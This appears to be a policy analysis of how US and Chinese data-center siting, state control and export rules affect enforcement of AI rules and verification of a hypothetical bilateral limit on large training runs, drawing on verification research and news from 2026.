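State planning may make AI rules easier to enforce in China. The reported 2 trillion yuan plan would put most of its sites under China Mobile and China Telecom, whose senior managers answer to the Communist Party. Large projects need national approval, so a handful of officials could require safety measures before construction starts. Officials can also instruct private companies without a new law, as the H200 orders show.

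China already requires every foreign-backed data center project to pass reviews of national security, cybersecurity and data compliance, according to *How to Pick Your Hub*, by the consultant Miranda Dai. Most applications stall because foreign companies' usual records don't satisfy regulators, who want complete logs of data crossing the border, kept for a long time. Approval typically takes five to seven months for a joint venture and eight to 12 for a wholly foreign-owned project. An AI regulator could similarly demand logs of training runs, but the current reviews don't cover purely Chinese projects, which include most of the largest sites.

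Provinces are a weak point in enforcement because they compete for the companies they would have to police. The Strategist reports that local governments offer vouchers to subsidize AI development, and that these are more generous in Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu than in many western areas. Officials who use subsidies to attract companies have little reason to turn them away over a safety rule. If only some provinces enforced the rule, companies could build in the others.

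The largest technology companies are also harder to direct than the state operators. The 2 trillion yuan plan doesn't include spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Insider. Conditions on the plan's money would not apply to data centers these companies paid for themselves, though Beijing could still enforce rules through site approvals and power supply.

The most serious objection is that China's planners want more compute. They have been willing to give some up to build a domestic chip industry, and the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong equal more than a quarter of the country's official AI compute. But that industry should eventually give China more compute, while a safety rule that slowed training would not. The Decoder suggests that officials left the H200 order vague so they could relax it if Chinese models fell too far behind.

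The chip rules are therefore good evidence that state direction makes it easier to enforce a rule that national leaders care about. Those rules give little reason to expect strict enforcement of safety rules, because there is no comparable case in which Beijing held back computing to make AI safer.

### American contracts and friendlier states

The American system has its own advantages. A few companies own most of the largest sites, so federal officials could apply AI rules to much of the country's frontier compute by dealing with perhaps ten companies. These companies have assets to lose and sign detailed contracts for land, power and tax breaks. Courts can enforce those contracts against a governor's friends as well as critics, and such even-handed enforcement is harder to rely on with informal orders in China.

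But no single body has all the enforcement powers. A county can refuse a permit, a state can withdraw a tax break and a utility can end a contract, while the federal government has most of the expertise on AI security. Getting them to act together against one company would take time, and some would have good reasons to refuse. For example, Umatilla, the Oregon city that relies on data-center taxes, would be unlikely to enforce a rule that might close its largest taxpayers.

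A developer can also move to a friendlier state, so a state that put safety conditions on new sites could lose projects while the models got no safer. Developers would be more likely to accept the conditions if the state tied them to a benefit. Texas's sales-tax exemption is worth about $1.6 billion to a one-gigawatt site, and testing a model probably costs far less. But a strict limit on training could cost a company more than the exemption is worth.

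A developer's threat to leave is strongest before construction. Once a gigawatt campus is running, the owner could move the chips elsewhere but would leave behind about $12 billion in buildings, land and utility works, and might wait years for electricity at the new site. But local officials have little leverage left by then, so governments that want lasting influence need to secure it before construction starts, through multi-year agreements such as tax deals and leases.

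### When companies rent compute abroad

Neither government can use its own land or power grid to control a data center in Malaysia. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, told The Straits Times that overseas sites supply about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing can still give orders to Tencent, but it can't inspect those sites or cut their power.

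The United States has found a partial substitute in export law. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license when a data center outside the United States uses American-controlled chips to give companies headquartered in China more than a certain amount of computing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of binary digits in the format. For H100s in 8-bit format:

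12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips

Tencent's lease is more than 130 times larger, even assuming its chips are no faster than H100s. The rule also covers chips that are already installed, so a foreign owner may need American permission to take on a new customer. Companies that already provide this much computing have 90 days to get a license, and suppliers must ask whether a data center's customers are Chinese, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

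The rule's first effects appeared within days. The Straits Times reports that bankers paused a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site meant to serve ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress had expected the compute that Chinese companies could use abroad to nearly triple during 2027, to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

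The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The Commerce Department used to say that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and it supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department now says that these rentals have been illegal since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief.

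The rule also fails to cover an American developer that trains a model in the Persian Gulf to avoid conditions at home, because it restricts only Chinese customers. California's law would still apply to that developer, but a zoning board, utility or federal landlord in the United States would have no control over the site.

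## Verifying an international agreement under each model

Export rules such as the November 2026 rule restrict compute abroad without the other country's consent. If the United States and China both wanted to limit the most dangerous training runs, they would need an agreement and a way to check each other's compliance. Neither government has proposed such an agreement, but it is possible to work out what the checks would involve and where each country's siting system would help or hinder them.

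Suppose the two countries agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold in California's law, without the other's consent. An H100 running at 40% of its top 16-bit speed, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3, performs 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run at the limit therefore takes:

10²⁷ ÷ (3.4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29 million H100-days

| Compute used | H100-equivalents | Time to reach the limit |
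|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, latest estimate | 1.5 million | 20 days |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | About a year |
| A small AI data center | 5,000 | 16 years |

Training in 8-bit format could almost halve these times. The limit is only an illustration, but any such cap affects the largest campuses first and smaller ones only if they work together.

### What inspectors could do now

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation each one needs. A government can use satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence without the other side's permission. It needs permission to inspect data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The remaining two methods, location tracking and automatic reports of forbidden use, depend on features in the chips, and nobody yet knows how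 well those features would work in practice. Some of the other methods have long records in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, uses satellite images to check countries' reports on their nuclear work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a catalogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives rough lead times for verification mechanisms. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host country let them in. Engineers could probably design and test one type of secure monitoring device in less than two years, then attach it to existing chips. Most of the other mechanisms need years of research. Scher and Thiergart still think countries could verify many agreements at short notice, because physical access can often replace missing technology.

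*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the RAND think tank, describes six largely independent "layers" of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, which either intercept the data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. If fully developed, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so a country that evaded one could still be caught by another. But Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

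| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Satellites, customs and financial records | Usable now without the other side's permission, according to Wasil and colleagues |
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Immediate once the host allows them, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation needed, but uncertain effectiveness, according to Baker and colleagues |
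| Slow outside connections for groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure devices added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Network taps, sensors and repeated calculations | Unsolved technical problems, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Security features inside chips | Unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing, according to Baker and colleagues |

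An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore rely mainly on inspectors entering buildings and interviewing staff. Access to sites would matter more than it would if chips had built-in monitoring.

### Declaring the sites

Inspectors need a list of sites to start from. The Chinese government could probably produce one within weeks, since it already registers data centers above 250 kW through its surveys. The US government would first have to make companies report their clusters, as it briefly did under President Biden, and a lawsuit could delay that.

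The amount of verification work depends on the smallest site that countries have to declare. Scher and Thiergart warn that an agreement may have to cover fairly small data centers, because several groups of around 5,000 chips could train a model together. China's domestic stock of 2.2 million to 3.6 million H100-equivalents could fill at most 720 sites of at least that size, and the American stock of roughly 11 million to 18 million could fill at most 3,600. The real numbers must be far lower, because the biggest campuses hold so much of each country's stock.

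Market choice in the United States has concentrated more compute in the largest sites than state planning has in China. Five American campuses hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, twice China's official national total, so inspectors could cover all of it by visiting five sites. China's compute is spread over smaller sites, including many of the centers that local governments built in cities outside the hubs. The hubs would still save inspectors some travel. For example, a team based in Hohhot or Ulanqab could cover the Horinger cluster, which holds nearly all of Inner Mongolia's compute.

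China's declaration would be easier to produce than the American one but harder to confirm. Chinese officials could compare the American declaration with public records, while American officials would have to rely more on satellites and intelligence.

### Why a rival won't accept a government's own ledger

A falsified register can look the same from abroad as an accurate one. Digital signatures like those on Xiamen's daily reports can't show whether a report is true, because they only identify who sent it.

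Inspectors can test the entries in a register by visiting a random sample of the listed sites. If 5% of the entries are false, inspectors who visit 60 sites have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false entry. But even visiting every listed site might not reveal one that the government had left off.

To find omissions, the rival has to compile its own list of sites without using the register, then check that list against it. If the register leaves out 5% of sites and the rival finds 60 sites at random, there is again a 95% chance that at least one is missing from the register. In practice the sample wouldn't be random, because large sites are easier to find. Even so, China could try this test on the United States with public data, since most of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database are American. Epoch AI has documented only three or four Chinese sites, too few for the United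 States to do the same, though US intelligence agencies presumably know of many more.

China's records might also cause false alarms, since some cities have reasons to overstate their compute. If a city has registered 20,000 chips and inspectors find 14,000, the Americans may suspect that the other 6,000 are at a secret site, even though those chips never existed. Beijing would have to correct its local figures before declaring them, and it might not want to show a rival how wrong they had been.

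### Matching chips with production and sales

A count at declared sites is more convincing if it agrees with a separate count of the chips that a country has made or bought. The comparison works like a stock check in a warehouse:

starting stock + chips made + imports − exports − scrapped chips = chips at declared sites + chips in storage

Any shortfall on the right-hand side could mean a mistake or an undeclared site, and even a small percentage can be a lot of compute. Epoch AI put the world's stock at about 15 million H100-equivalents in November 2025. A 5% error would be 750,000 H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of what Colossus 2 held in June 2026. That much compute could finish a run at the example limit in 39 days.

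The stock has roughly doubled since then. In September 2026 Epoch AI's site database listed 13.9 million H100-equivalents, an estimated 44% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 32 million. A 5% error is now 1.6 million, slightly more than Colossus 2 holds. The total is very uncertain. If the database covered anywhere from 30% to 78%, the range Epoch AI gave in November, the total in September was between 18 million and 46 million.

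The same percentage error also matters more in the country with more chips. A 5% error in the United States would be at least 550,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the limit in under two months. In China it would be 110,000 to 180,000, enough to reach the limit in five to nine months. China might therefore insist on a fixed allowance rather than a percentage. If each country could leave no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents unexplained, the United States would have to account for about 99% of its stock, while China could leave 3% to 4.5% of its own unexplained.

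American chips are mostly easier to trace through commercial records. Nvidia reports its revenue, and its customers sometimes disclose their purchases, as in the filing for Colossus 2. But Google and Amazon fill many of their data centers with chips they designed themselves, which never appear as ordinary sales. Counting those chips would require factory records, and most of the factories are in Taiwan. Beijing would have to trust a Taiwanese company's figures or send someone to check them, and neither would be politically easy.

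Chinese-made chips are harder for foreigners to count because their makers, factories and buyers are often all in China. Outside estimates put sales of Huawei's Ascend 910C at 907,000 by March 2026. An estimated 105,000 of those, about 12%, are in Horinger, and the locations of most of the others are not public. As domestic chips replace Nvidia's, foreign sales records will cover less of China's stock. Each chip needs a known amount of high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could check Huawei's figures against its memory purchases, but only if the memory suppliers also opened their sales records.

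Owners of smuggled chips have reason to hide them from American investigators, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty for those who declare them by a certain date. Congress might find that hard to accept.

The countries would also have to define an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to cover only the chips it lists, as American export controls do. A list limited to data-center chips would leave out the million or more Nvidia gaming and workstation cards that Chinese companies bought in 2026.

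### Checking what declared sites are doing

Even a complete chip count doesn't show whether anyone has broken the limit. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their activity to detect a forbidden training run.

One approach is to account for chip time. The operator records every job, and the verifier repeats a sample of the jobs on other computers to check the record. The operator then has to show that too little time is unaccounted for to fit a forbidden run. Colossus 2 has 135 million H100-days of computing in a 90-day quarter. A run at the example limit takes 29 million, or 22% of that, so inspectors would have to account for at least 78% of the site's capacity to rule one out. Horinger has only 7.3 million H100-days in a quarter, so it couldn't reach the limit alone in that time even if inspectors accounted for none of its capacity. They would still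 have to carry its unexplained time forward, since a run can last longer than a quarter.

The largest American campuses would therefore need much closer supervision than any known Chinese site. Their better chips make a fast run possible, so a verifier can't relax the check, even though operators might reasonably object that it penalizes them for having those chips.

Repeating jobs also requires a cluster that both countries trust not to leak models or code. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues list other missing tools, including sensors that can estimate a cluster's total work from signals such as power use, and ways to detect jobs an operator has designed to mislead the check.

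Sites that only answer users' requests may be easier to check. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything outside it. The outside connection could carry text to and from users but would be too slow for groups to exchange the updates that training requires. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

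China's siting policy could make verification easier if companies followed the planners' division between offline computing in remote hubs and faster services near the cities. Restricting urban sites to slow outside connections could then cover much of the compute there, and inspectors could concentrate on the hubs. But Ulanqab is close enough to serve users in Beijing, so a site's location is weak evidence of what it is doing. An American company could just as easily declare that one of its sites was for inference only.

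### State operators and private ones

State ownership would make it easier for China to let inspectors in. Beijing could order China Mobile to open a data center to them and expect it to comply within days. An American company might ask a court to keep foreign inspectors out, and Congress would probably have to pass a law giving inspectors access.

The same control makes interviews less informative. According to Baker and colleagues, the effectiveness of whistleblower programs depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. If the Chinese government ordered a forbidden run at a state operator's site, the managers, the regulator and the police would all answer to the Communist Party. An employee who told a foreign inspector would take an enormous risk.

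Concealing a run at Stargate Abilene would require more people with separate interests to keep quiet, because different companies own the chips, use them and supply the power. Each company has its own records, and its employees can change jobs or talk to reporters. This obstacle to concealment would be smaller at Colossus 2, where one company owns the site and uses the chips. Some large campuses in China also involve separate private firms, such as VNET's campus in Ulanqab, where ByteDance may be the tenant.

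Wasil and colleagues recommend regular face-to-face interviews with employees, since a government could stop employees from contacting inspectors. In either country, the interviews would be most useful at sites where several companies work.

### Buildings that hold more than AI chips

Many data centers contain ordinary servers as well as AI chips. An inspector at Horinger, for instance, would want to walk through the northern zone to confirm that it holds no powerful AI chips. The visit might take only a day, but it could expose the equipment of customers whose work has nothing to do with AI.

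In the United States, xAI's Atlanta cluster shares a building with other tenants, whose contracts may promise privacy that the landlord can't waive for all of them. A Chinese state operator could probably open a whole technology park to inspectors more easily, although private tenants there have secrets too. Either government could reduce this problem by requiring new AI clusters to occupy separate halls with their own meters and entrances. China could add that condition to its national approvals. In the United States, it would more likely come from a reporting law or from operators that wanted to avoid inspections of their other customers.

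Military computing is much harder to deal with. Both countries would want to exempt it, but a complete exemption would leave room to break the agreement. The two sides could instead limit the power each exempt hall receives and measure that power from outside. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, a 5 MW hall holds at most about 5,900 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the number needed to finish a run at the example limit in a quarter. The agreement would also need to cap the number of exempt halls and lower the power limit as chips became more efficient.

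American siting policy is making verification harder by offering commercial developers land on Army bases and at Savannah River, which supports the nuclear weapons program. The US government is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors at either, whereas a campus in Abilene would be far easier to open to them. China's public surveys don't show how much AI hardware its military has or whether the military shares sites with commercial operators.

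### Looking for undeclared sites

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because few companies make advanced chips and data centers may be hard to detect. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images and public information as useful but less robust additions to their six layers.

Searches are still useful because tracking can't account for chips that disappeared before it began. How easily a search could find an undeclared site depends heavily on the site's size. If all 750,000 missing H100-equivalents from the earlier example were in one place, they would need about 640 MW of IT power at Colossus 2's efficiency and about 1,570 MW at Horinger's. A large undeclared site using Chinese chips would therefore be more conspicuous than one with the same compute using American chips, though that difference will shrink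 if Chinese chips become more efficient.

Power records could help narrow the search. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have used electricity consumption to question China's reported economic growth, but they caution that rough energy figures may reveal only large violations. State companies run China's grid, so Beijing could collect the data centrally but also withhold them from a rival. American records are spread among many utilities and regulators, which makes them slower to collect and harder for Washington to suppress.

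Hub designation does little to help inspectors find undeclared data centers. The hubs are places where the government already admits it has data centers, and an undeclared site could be anywhere. An agreement could help more by forbidding interference with monitoring satellites, as nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow have done.

An agreement that covered only Chinese and American territory would also miss the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is about a million H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating AI compute in fewer countries makes verification easier, because fewer governments have to take part. After his November trip to Asia, President Trump said that the United States would not let its companies build data centers abroad, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he carried that out,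 new American clusters would be easier to cover, but covering existing ones in places like the Persian Gulf would still require the host country's cooperation.

### Secrecy, scattered training and cheaper models

The most immediate objection is that inspectors could be spies. An inspector who can verify a training run might also learn how to copy it, and the model's weights could be worth more than the building. Baker and colleagues propose that trusted devices analyze the data and report only whether the operator followed the rules. No such system is yet secure against a determined government. Until one is, inspectors could only count chips and watch the entrances, which would protect most secrets but leave the use of the chips largely unverified. This weaker agreement could still reveal that a country had acquired far more compute than it admitted.

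Distributed training threatens any verification system that concentrates on large campuses. A hundred sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each could reach the example limit in about two months if they worked together as efficiently as one campus. Slow connections between sites currently make that difficult, but better training methods could make it easier. The countries could respond by declaring smaller sites and tracking individual chips, but both measures would make the agreement more expensive and intrusive. Inspectors would also have to cover the smaller sites, which would reduce the advantage of having a few large American campuses.

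Falling compute needs are the hardest problem. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁷ operations to train would take 1.25 × 10²⁶, and Horinger could train it in about 45 days instead of a year. The countries could lower the limit every year, but it would then cover more sites and eventually more ordinary research. Compute limits therefore give countries time to develop other safeguards, but can't permanently prevent a particular kind of model.

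Large amounts of compute would remain important even then, because better algorithms also make the largest clusters more powerful, and a company needs many chips to run a model for millions of users. An agreement could focus less on training and more on this large-scale use. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a model in use, and suggest keeping the weights inside a few secure data centers. That would suit large, well-guarded campuses in either country, but it wouldn't work for models whose weights anyone can download.

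Baker and colleagues also warn that a country could obey a limit perfectly and still develop something dangerous, so the two governments would have to show separately that the limit reduces the risk they care about.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The two governments have started to discuss AI risks but have not publicly discussed limits on compute. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first dialogue in September 2026. Later that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

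Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without explaining what they would be. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance with the military pledge. The pledge would be harder to verify than a training limit, because an inspector can count chips but can't easily tell who made a battlefield decision.

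The next formal session was due on November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but by early December there was no public confirmation that it had taken place. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that the expected agenda covered definitions of serious risks, rules for reporting incidents, and wider international participation. Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither the 玉渊谭天 article nor the Straits Times article mentions chip counts, data-center declarations or training limits.

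Outside the dialogue, the two countries still compete over compute. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips and rented compute three days before the Shenzhen meeting. That week, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the United States and nine partners had promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Better tracking of exports could help a future verifier, but the restrictions encourage China to make its own chips, which do not appear in foreign sales records.

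Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*) that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Even the planned US-China channel for AI incidents was not operating by mid-November. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

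A compute agreement would need similar preparation, starting with an American register of large clusters and Chinese figures that outsiders could check. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs to develop the methods. The two countries could begin with a trial chip count at one commercial campus each, well away from any military site. They would not need to agree on a limit first.
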